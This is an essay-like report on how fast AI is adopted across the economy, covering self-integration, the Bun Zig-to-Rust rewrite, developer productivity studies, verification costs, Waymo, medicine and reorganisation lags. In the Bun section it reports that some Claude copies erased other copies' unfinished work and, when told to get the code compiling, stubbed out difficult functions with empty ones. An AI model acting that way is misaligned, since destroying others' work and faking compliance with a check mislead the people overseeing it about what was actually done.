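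The dating exercise leaves out how long a payoff lasts, a question raised by the computer boom. At that boom's pace, nine years of faster growth would raise output per hour about 14% above what it would otherwise have been, and twenty-five years would raise it about 44%. For someone planning a pension fund or a national budget, that difference could matter more than whether the boom starts in 2041 or 2046.

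## What AI can do to install itself: software and integration

An AI system can do some of the work of fitting itself into a firm. It can write the software that connects it to the firm's records, convert old programs into a modern language, document how a department handles an invoice, and answer a new user's questions at any hour. With the dynamo, architects, electrical engineers and toolmakers had to do the equivalent work of redesigning the factory. Computers could do a little of it, since one program could install another, but people had to write every instruction. If AI's self-deployment works well, it could shorten both the adoption lag and the payoff lag.

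Claims about AI's ability to install itself range from the modest one that it makes installation cheaper and quicker to the bold one that a sufficiently capable AI would hardly need installing.

### What needs no installation

An office worker can use a chatbot through a web browser, on networks, laptops and phones that are already in place, whereas a factory owner who wanted electric power needed wires, motors and often a new building. The AI Futures Project argues that AI is "near-trivial to integrate" because people can use it much as a lawyer consults a paralegal. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

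The group contrasts this with older software for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. To use it, a hospital's medical director had to hold meetings, pay the supplier, hire specialists to connect the software to the hospital's systems and send doctors on training courses. Doctors who use ChatGPT have mostly skipped these steps.

They have also left the hospital's systems unchanged. A doctor can paste in a treatment plan and ask what it overlooks, but only for patients the doctor thinks to ask about. An AI that monitors every patient's chart and alerts a nurse needs access to the records, and somebody has to decide what it may see and who must respond to its alerts overnight. The 76% figure is good evidence that personal use can spread quickly without the hospital's help, but much weaker evidence about connected use, which still requires an integration project.

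### The drop-in worker

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected AI companies to build a "drop-in remote worker" that would join a firm much as a new employee does and use the same messaging and office software. The firm would not need to redesign anything, because the job already exists. He also thought many firms would not have finished integrating weaker models by the time the drop-in worker arrived, so the economic value of AI could rise abruptly.

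The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) uses a similar idea in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* to explain why AI has so far had limited economic effects. He calls the usual talk of slow diffusion "cope" and thinks it hides the fact that current models lack the abilities that would make them widely valuable. Following the writer Steven Byrnes, he argues that skilled immigrants fit into a foreign economy straight away, without anyone rebuilding it for them. An AI with the same abilities should fit in even faster, since it could read a company's entire message history and shared files in minutes.

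Patel also notes that a supply chain of companies now builds practice environments in which models learn to navigate a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. A worker who could learn on the job would not need most of these environments.

The comparison with hiring supports a shorter lag, but not instant adoption. A new accountant, however able, takes weeks to learn which clients pay late and whose approval matters. The firm checks references, grants access to the bank account gradually, and has a manager review the early work. Employers have developed these routines for people over a very long time, and they have few for AI. They also have reason to be more cautious with AI, because a thousand copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Still, hiring takes weeks or months, so if installing AI became as easy as hiring, forty years would be far too long an estimate of the lag.

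Slow uptake is also weaker evidence of limited ability than Patel suggests. For example, ChatGPT's "thinking" models went largely unused for almost a year, until ChatGPT began selecting them automatically. Patel could fairly reply that people would benefit from an AI as capable as a human colleague without having to find it in a menu.

AI is slow to install partly because models lack certain abilities. A model that can't learn a firm's habits by watching needs someone to write them down, and a model that often makes mistakes needs more checks around it. Better models should need less of this work, so the effort of installing today's models probably overstates what later ones will require. How much less they will need is an open question, since someone must still give even an excellent model access to the firm's systems.

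In 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took the middle position that AI spreads fast but not instantly. This seems right, but "fast" could mean two years or fifteen, a big difference for anyone planning a career.

The drop-in worker also challenges a lesson of factory electrification, that a new technology yields little until firms redesign their work. Group drive saved factories little on fuel because fuel was a small part of their costs, but labour is a much larger part. If wages are 60% of a firm's costs and AI takes over a tenth of that work at half the price, the firm's total costs fall by 3%.

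0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.03

The firm saves 3% of its total costs without reorganizing. If AI took over half the work, the firm would save 15%. Redesign might well bring larger gains, as it did in the factories, but AI would be worth having even before that.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

The best single example of AI doing installation work is the rewrite of Bun, a program that developers use to run and package JavaScript code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the project. Bun was 535,496 lines of Zig, a programming language that leaves programmers to release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so kept causing leaks and crashes. Rust prevents many such mistakes automatically. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, thought that converting the program by hand would take three engineers who knew it well about a year, during which they could do little else, and he says they would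 never have done it.

In May 2026 Sumner translated the code from Zig to Rust in eleven days with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, for about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. He first spent around three hours working out with the model how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, then tried the method on three files. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at a time. One copy translated a file, two others looked for reasons the translation was wrong, and another applied the corrections.

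The first complete draft did not run. After the team resolved some circular dependencies, Rust's compiler, which turns code into a working program, reported about 16,000 errors. The copies of Claude worked through them in parallel.

Early on, several copies also ran commands that set aside or erased the others' unfinished work. When told to get everything to compile, some replaced difficult functions with empty ones. Sumner watched for such problems and changed the instructions instead of repairing the code by hand.

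He merged the new version once it had passed all of Bun's existing tests, which make over a million individual checks. The tests missed nineteen known faults, which the team has since fixed. Most occurred where a line looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, began running on the new version about five weeks after the merge. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, searched the copy of Claude Code on his own computer and found the names of 563 Rust files, which confirms that Anthropic had shipped it.

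Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model he used. The cost, the eleven days and the estimate of a year by hand are his own figures. But the product is in use, and the saving would be very large even if the manual job took half as long as he estimates.

The project is relevant to David's point that old software doesn't wear out, so companies seldom have an occasion to rewrite it. If a rewrite takes two weeks instead of a year, a company can justify one without a crisis.

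But few companies have software as easy to convert as Bun. Its tests did not depend on the language the program was written in, so Claude could use them to check whether each part still worked. An insurer's forty-year-old claims system may have few tests, and some of its odd behaviour may be mistakes that other departments rely on. AI can write new tests, but somebody has to decide which behaviour is correct. Sumner had also written the original program, while the people who wrote the insurer's system may have retired.

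He deliberately kept Bun's structure the same, and hardly anyone noticed when Claude Code switched over. That was the right aim for Bun. An insurer that did the same would have a modern program that followed the old approval steps, like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept its line shafts. Converting the code would remove one obstacle to redesigning the work, but the insurer would still have to do the redesign.

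### A company that set out to double its output

Programmers can start using an AI coding tool within minutes, so a software company is a good place to see how much of the lag in benefits remains when installation is easy. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one such company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check before it joins the main program.

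The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use did not change in those months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. Adopting the tools brought an immediate gain of about 12%, and the rest came as developers used them more.

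Output is hard to attribute when nearly everyone in a company changes at once. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, estimate average gains of roughly 14% and 18%, but neither estimate was statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time. The effect is fairly clearly positive, but its size remains uncertain.

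The developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

Code review became the bottleneck. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number while reviewers rose to only 1.5 times theirs, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. The company responded by having AI check the code too. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with a human review fell from 89% to 68%. Human reviews with a written comment became much rarer.

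This is a small example of self-deployment, because AI took over part of a process that its own output had overloaded. It is unclear whether the new process is as good. Developers did not undo changes more often, but He and colleagues warn that their measures miss many defects, outages and problems that make code harder to maintain.

The gain was much smaller in old code. AI raised output by 44% in repositories (the stores that hold a project's code) created since 2022. In older ones the estimated gain was 12%, which could be due to chance. The company's core program dates from 2012, and most large firms depend on software at least that old. The older repositories also use older technology, so the study can't separate the effect of age from that of the programming language. A conversion like Bun's might remove the obstacle if it is the language, but a faithful conversion would preserve any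 problems caused by years of tangled design.

He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry, since this company was keen on AI and put no limit on spending. Its monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. Even in these conditions, by the most favourable estimate, developers took about nine months from first use to double their output. That payoff lag is very short compared with those of electric power or office computers, but far longer than the few minutes the tool took to install.

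### From code to software that people use

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, examined whether faster coding leads to more finished software. They studied over 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They paired each adopter of an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-adopters in the current year were probably using AI privately. The table gives the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

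| Stage of the work | Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types (%) | Agents that work alongside the developer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228 | 741 |
| Files changed | 51 | 187 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36 | 109 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 65 |
| Projects worked on | 14 | 26 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 |

Demirer and colleagues add up the effects of successive tools and report that commits rose by as much as 180% and releases by 30%. The 180% includes agents that work alone, which cannot publish releases themselves, while the 30% leaves them out. A fairer comparison excludes these agents from both figures, and the gap is still wide, at about 140% against 30%.

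Part of the increase in coding may have come from developers adopting new tools just before busy periods. When Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a popular tool without AI, commits were still 23% higher months after adoption. That increase is too small to account for all of the agents' effect, and some of it may have come from Docker making developers more productive.

To explain why the gains shrink, they use a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. The important quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one can make up for less of the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. In a standard formula of this kind, with everything starting at 1 and their estimated weights of about 0.75 and 0.25, the output of a stage is:

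output = (0.75 × previous stage⁻³ + 0.25 × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 is (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If developers put in the same effort as before and the previous stage's output doubles, this stage's output rises by 43%. If the previous stage's output grows tenfold, this stage's output rises by 59%, and any further increase would add barely more. Repeating the calculation for the five stages between lines of code and releases shows that even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%, if AI did nothing else.

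Agents did better than that, with a 20% gain in releases, because they also help with later stages such as preparing pull requests. Demirer and colleagues describe their model as highly stylised, so the 9% is an illustration of how bottlenecks work. It suggests that progress in self-deployment will depend less on how fast AI writes the connecting software than on how many other steps it can take over.

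A count of releases may also miss some of the gain, because a team that releases monthly can put more into each update without changing the count.

The results for finished apps are more discouraging. The number of new apps rose from mid-2025 in most of the four online marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them, and a larger share of new apps did not reach even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have discovered them yet. People also have limited time for apps, so better ones would mostly take users from others.

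These figures provide little evidence about the software that matters most for installing AI. A program that links a hospital's records to an AI model, for example, never appears in an app store. Demirer and colleagues point out that their study does not cover business and internal software, which much of the self-deployment claim is about.

Earlier evidence also suggests that AI-written code adds less than its volume implies. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Who is using AI to code?* that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but raised code contributions by only 3.6%.

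Two studies differ on why the gains grow after adoption. He and colleagues found that output at the company with the doubling target rose with each developer's accumulated use, but they could not separate this from the effect of better models released over the same months. Demirer and colleagues studied people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. The effect on their coding settled down for months and then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, so they think better models explain most of the growth. This favours Patel's view that the models' ability has been the main constraint, at least on how much code people write. If he is right, firms that adopt later may catch up quickly, because they can start with the better model and will have missed little useful practice.

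### Why AI companies still send engineers

OpenAI and Anthropic both employ engineers, usually called "forward-deployed engineers", who help customers get AI running in their businesses. These companies have a strong incentive to automate the job and early access to the best models, so the fact that people still do it is evidence against the bold version of the claim that AI can deploy itself.

The work resembles the free engineering that Detroit Edison offered manufacturers in 1905. An ordinary customer goes through installation once, but a supplier learns from each one and can use what it learns to improve the product, so the next customer may need fewer engineers.

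Much of an engineer's work on site is finding things out. The manual may say that a refund needs one signature, while the staff know that refunds above a certain amount go to a particular manager. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, reports Demirer's view that AI can clear bottlenecks as long as they don't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. Connecting a model to a refund system depends on both kinds of knowledge. An AI might be good at interviewing the staff and reading old cases, but employees would have to be willing to tell it how they really work. Engineers also reassure customers and help sell the product, so a company might keep sending them even if the technical work became trivial.

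The number of these engineers is therefore a poor measure of how far AI can install itself. Suppose a supplier completes 100 installations a year at 1,000 hours each. If AI cuts each one to 250 hours and demand rises to 600 installations, the supplier needs 150,000 hours of work instead of 100,000, so it would hire more engineers even though AI had automated most of the job. The hours needed for each similar installation would be a much better measure, especially if suppliers also reported how many customers were still using the system a year later.

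Even a large saving in those hours might not shorten the whole lag much. Suppose an installation takes twelve months, with nine spent writing software, documenting processes and training staff, and three spent getting approvals and deciding who is responsible for mistakes. If AI makes the first nine months' work ten times faster, the project takes just under four months. But if the firm had waited five years before starting, the total delay falls only from six years to about five years and four months.

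Cheaper installation could also shorten the five years, because more firms would find the project worth trying, particularly small ones that cannot afford a team of engineers. It would be less help to an insurer that is waiting for its regulator to decide what an AI may approve.

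## What still waits on people, law and physical capital

AI can do much of the software work needed to install it, but software was only one cause of delay. Someone has to check what an AI system produces and take responsibility for its mistakes. Managers and staff have to learn how to work with it, and some industries need new buildings or machines before they can use it much.

### Checking the work

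In May 2026 the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey argued that the need to check AI's output creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools mostly avoided. Computers sped up calculation and the search for information, and people could usually rely on the results. A spreadsheet might spread a typing error, but it added correctly, and an online copy of a report matched the printed one. A language model writes the report itself and can make plausible mistakes. Only someone who knows the subject is likely to catch them, so the firm still needs the expertise it hoped to do without. Frey calls the cost of checking a "verification tax".

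As an invented example, an analyst takes 60 minutes to write a report. An AI drafts it in 2 minutes, the analyst spends 30 checking the draft, and one draft in ten is so bad that the analyst has to start again by hand. The average time per report is:

2 + 30 + (0.1 × 60) = 38 minutes

The analyst saves 22 minutes by using AI. A model that wrote instantly would save only 2 more minutes, while one whose drafts took half as long to check would save 15 more. If checking took more than 52 minutes, the analyst would finish sooner without AI.

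Frey cites two studies that fit this pattern. In customer support, where answers are fairly easy to judge, an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14%. In a randomised trial by METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, experienced programmers working on their own projects took about 19% longer with AI. Most of the extra time went into prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting.

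METR's programmers used tools from early 2025, so the result is probably out of date. At the software company that set out to double its output, developers got more done with AI. Checking became the bottleneck, as Frey would expect, but the company eased it within months by letting AI do more of the reviewing. This may have let through faults that nobody has found yet.

The verification tax, the work of checking AI output, delays only the firms that do it. In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency court motion with citations that AI had made up. The firm's reviewers missed them, and the opposing lawyers caught them. Frey thinks firms will need records of where each claim came from and clear standards for a proper check, and he expects these to develop much more slowly than the models. He also worries that firms that hire fewer junior lawyers and analysts will later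 have nobody able to do the checking.

Checking AI's work should take less effort as trust grows. A manager reads everything a new employee writes, and a year later reads only a sample. A firm can do the same with AI once it knows how often the system is wrong. It can learn this only from a track record, which takes a long time to build where mistakes can kill people.

### Where mistakes are dangerous

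Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence for slow change comes from high-stakes work. For earlier research, they had listed about 50 uses of software that makes predictions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime or a child will suffer abuse. They report in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that most of these programs still use simple, decades-old statistical methods. They attribute this largely to safety, because developers find it hard to anticipate how a more complex model will behave in every situation.

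Their main example is a sepsis predictor from Epic, which makes medical records software for hospitals. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. This made the program look good at detecting sepsis in old records, but a prediction that depends on the doctor's own diagnosis doesn't help the doctor. The case also weakens Frey's contrast with earlier digital tools, which holds better for spreadsheets than for software that makes predictions.

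Self-driving cars took more than two decades, largely because developers couldn't let them practise freely, and proving that they rarely cause fatal crashes adds to the wait. If something has never happened in n miles, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3 ÷ n per mile. Americans have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles driven, so a company would need about 300 million miles without one to show that its cars do no worse. Injury crashes are hundreds of times more common, so the same test takes less than a million miles. A bigger fleet collects miles faster, but regulators want evidence before they allow one, and a major software update partly restarts the count.

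The AI Futures Project, which expects bold adopters to set the pace, replies that Narayanan and Kapoor have looked only at the most cautious ones. Doctors and lawyers have started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions. The group also points to Grok, X's chatbot, which began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update in 2025. Its owner took it down briefly, and millions of people kept using it afterwards. The group concludes that AI has been slow to learn driving because it uses data inefficiently, since some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. AI's data efficiency could improve.

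If AI learned more efficiently, a self-driving system would need less practice, but proving it safe would take just as long. A state gives a teenager a licence after a short test because it has about a century's experience of human drivers, and because one bad driver endangers only the people nearby, but a fault in a fleet's software affects every car at once.

### Driverless cars in 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has recently grown fast enough to fit the argument about bold adopters. It gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 by 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), citing the company's own safety data, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June. They had 0.67 injury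 crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo has an interest in these figures, but the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) describes a separate analysis of federal data in which the crash rate per mile is falling.

Waymo still accounts for a tiny share of American driving. It adds around 50 million miles a quarter, or 200 million a year, while Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year. Even if its mileage doubled every year, Waymo would need about 13 years to reach half of today's total. It gave a record 1.5 million rides in California in September, but *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that its cars carry no passenger for nearly half the distance they drive.

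In November, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways. On the 5th, three of the company's cars had entered a closed construction zone, and the next day another tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars an "imminent hazard". Waymo had paused its freeway rides and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles after similar incidents in the spring, but according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the corrections did not prevent the November incidents. The ban does not cover city streets. Waymo also chose to suspend its freeway service in other states.

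Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly cite the construction zones as evidence for their view. Waymo, which had driven hundreds of millions of miles, worked on them for about six months without solving the problem. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes how the company also enters new places in steps, from closed-course trials to phased tests on public roads. But Waymo spent most of the two decades making a car that could drive safely at all, and once it had one, its rides grew tenfold in about two years. Slow development therefore doesn't imply equally slow diffusion, at least in cities where regulators have already given permission.

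### Doctors, licences and liability

In medicine, many of the bold adopters are individual doctors and nurses. OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinical questions with AI, grew from 355 monthly users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to a JAMA study summarised in Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. About half of the questions concerned clinical decisions. The growth partly reflects the launch of a single product that hardly anyone used at the start. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that three of the study's co-authors also work for OpenEvidence. Anupam Jena, another co-author, contrasts this rapid uptake with that of electronic health records, which spread slowly until government regulation sped up their adoption.

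In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 72% of doctors reported using at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The share using AI to summarise research rose from 13% to 39%, while the share using it to help with diagnosis rose only from 12% to 17%. A doctor who reads a summary still makes the decision and is responsible for it, so this use doesn't require changes to the law or to how the hospital is organised.

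Keeping a doctor in charge also limits how much time AI can save. If AI cuts the time a doctor spends on each patient from 15 minutes to 12, the doctor can see 25% more patients. If AI handled some cases alone, those cases would take none of the doctor's time. Having a doctor in charge also doesn't guarantee that the AI's mistakes will be caught. About 70% of surgeons' questions to OpenEvidence concerned non-surgical topics, where surgeons are presumably less likely to notice a wrong answer.

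American law has reserved prescribing for licensed professionals for over a century. Utah has waived this rule for Doctronic, a start-up whose chatbot has been renewing prescriptions since January 2026. *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*, a Russian summary in The Insider, reports that 190 drugs are eligible and that Texas and Wyoming have made similar exceptions for AI companies. The federal drug regulator has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). A state government can therefore be a bold adopter too, and one state's permission may be enough for a company to start building a track record.

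KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* reports that human doctors reviewed every refill in the first phase, even with the waiver. Eleven members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to halt the programme, which the board had learnt about from the news. Patients may be another obstacle. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare, but Want Humans Making* (2026) reports that 3% of American adults are open to AI making a diagnosis on its own, and another 47% are open to it if a person does a final review. Doctors also want clear rules about who is liable when AI makes a mistake, which a better model can't provide.

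People can keep their jobs long after machines appear to match them. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said it was obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training radiologists. Narayanan notes in his World Bank slides that forecasters expect radiology to grow for decades. He adds that nobody seems to have explained this by identifying a skill at which radiologists beat AI. Legal responsibility is one possible reason. Radiologists also do more than read scans, and cheaper readings could increase demand for their work.

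### Learning to use AI

Factory electrification had to wait while architects and engineers learnt on the job, and the payoff from computers depended heavily on management. AI makes some of this learning easier, because people can ask it in ordinary language how to do something. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) describes a survey in which 89% of clinicians had used AI for work in the past year but only 20% had received any formal training in it. Evidently people can start without a course, but they may not be using AI well, and 92% of the doctors in the American Medical Association's survey wanted more education and training.

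Managers have a harder job, because they must decide which steps to drop and who should do what afterwards. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey. Among respondents at organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% reported scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. These agents plan and carry out several steps of work by themselves. Of all respondents, 80% said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% thought it had any effect on their organisation's earnings, about the same as the year before.

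These figures don't rule out an effect of agents on earnings. People at large organisations made up 36% of the sample, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, so a 13-point rise among them amounts to less than 5 points across the whole sample. If a third of the organisations behind that rise had begun to see an effect on earnings, the overall figure would have risen by less than two points. Even a random sample of this size could miss a change that small.

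The low level of the earnings figure is more informative than its lack of growth. Nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI, so most of these organisations have adopted it without yet seeing a gain in their accounts. About 6% of respondents reported large gains, and their organisations were unusual in redesigning work around AI instead of adding it to existing procedures. McKinsey sells advice on such redesigns, and the organisations with large gains may simply be better run, but the pattern agrees with earlier research on computers.

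### New firms instead of reorganised ones

The best electric factories were mostly new plants in growing industries, so AI might likewise spread through new firms while the old ones stay as they are. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, suggests that defenders of fast change could argue that nimble start-ups, or companies that disregard the rules as Uber disregarded taxi laws, might out-compete more cautious ones. Waymo, for example, carries passengers in 15 cities, and no taxi firm had to change its methods first.

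In McKinsey's survey, the share of large organisations scaling up AI agents has risen from 27% to 40%, while the share of smaller ones has stayed at 22%. But the smaller organisations include both decades-old family businesses and start-ups that have used AI since their first day, so the combined figure hides any advantage the start-ups have. Comparing firms by age within the same industry would be a much better test of whether newer firms are ahead.

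New firms also need time to grow. Suppose they begin with 1% of a market, and the ratio of their sales to those of the old firms rises by 40% a year. On the logistic curve they reach half the market after:

ln 99 ÷ ln 1.4 ≈ 14 years

If the ratio doubled every year, they would need between six and seven years. Replacement can therefore take as long as reorganisation. Competition may also push old firms to reorganise sooner, or new owners may buy them and change how they work, as American multinationals did with British workplaces.

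How easily new firms can enter depends on the industry. Someone who wants to sell marketing copy needs little more than a computer and a few customers. A new insurer needs a licence and enough capital to pay claims, and a new hospital needs a licence and a building. Start-ups are least able to bypass established firms in industries where law and equipment already cause long delays.

### Buildings and machines

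Manufacturers were slow to electrify because their old steam-powered factories were still worth running. Office AI mostly avoids this problem because it uses computers that firms already have, but in physical work firms still have the same reason to keep their existing equipment.

In McKinsey's survey, 12% of respondents reported scaling up AI agents in IT departments, but only 3% did in manufacturing. This is only indirect evidence about machinery, because agents are software and factories also use other kinds of AI, such as cameras that spot defects. The AI Futures Project also expects robots and refitted factories to take longer, but it doesn't think the barriers are insurmountable, especially if AI helps with the technical and bureaucratic work.

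Better designs would not remove the limits on production. For example, in an industry whose machines last 20 years, with an equal number of each age, one in twenty wears out each year. If AI helped engineers design a machine so good that owners wanted to replace everything more than ten years old, manufacturers would receive ten years' worth of orders at once. Factories built for ordinary replacement could fill only a tenth of those orders each year. To fill them faster, manufacturers would have to build new factories, and they might hesitate to do so for a surge in demand that would soon end.

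### Adding up the stages

How much AI shortens the whole lag depends on which stages it speeds up and whether the stages overlap. In the table, a hypothetical 30-year lag has four stages, and we assume AI makes the first two ten times faster.

| Stage | Years before | Years after |
|---|---|---|
| Building tools | 6 | 0.6 |
| Integration | 6 | 0.6 |
| Reorganisation | 10 | 10 |
| Replacing plant | 8 | 8 |
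| Total, one stage after another | 30 | 19.2 |
| Total, all stages at once | 10 | 10 |

If each stage can start only after the previous one ends, AI cuts the lag by about a third. Making the first two stages instant would save only another 1.2 years.

If all four stages run in parallel, the lag is 10 years, the length of the slowest stage. It would have been 10 years even before AI sped up the other stages, so faster tools and integration save no time. Most cases should fall between 10 and 19.2 years. A firm can start redesigning jobs while engineers are still connecting its systems, but it can't redesign much around a tool that nobody has built.

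The table probably overstates how much AI shortens the lag, because integration includes approvals as well as software. If three of the six years go to getting permission and deciding who is liable, and AI speeds up only the other three, integration takes 3.3 years and the total for consecutive stages rises to 21.9. But an accounting firm has almost no plant to replace. Without that stage, its lag would be 11.2 years if the stages were consecutive.

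Faster reorganisation would shorten the lag more than further improvements in software would. If competition from new firms halved the reorganisation stage to five years, the total lag would fall from 19.2 years to 14.2 with the stages in sequence. With all the stages in parallel, it would fall from 10 years to 8, because replacing the old machinery would still take that long.
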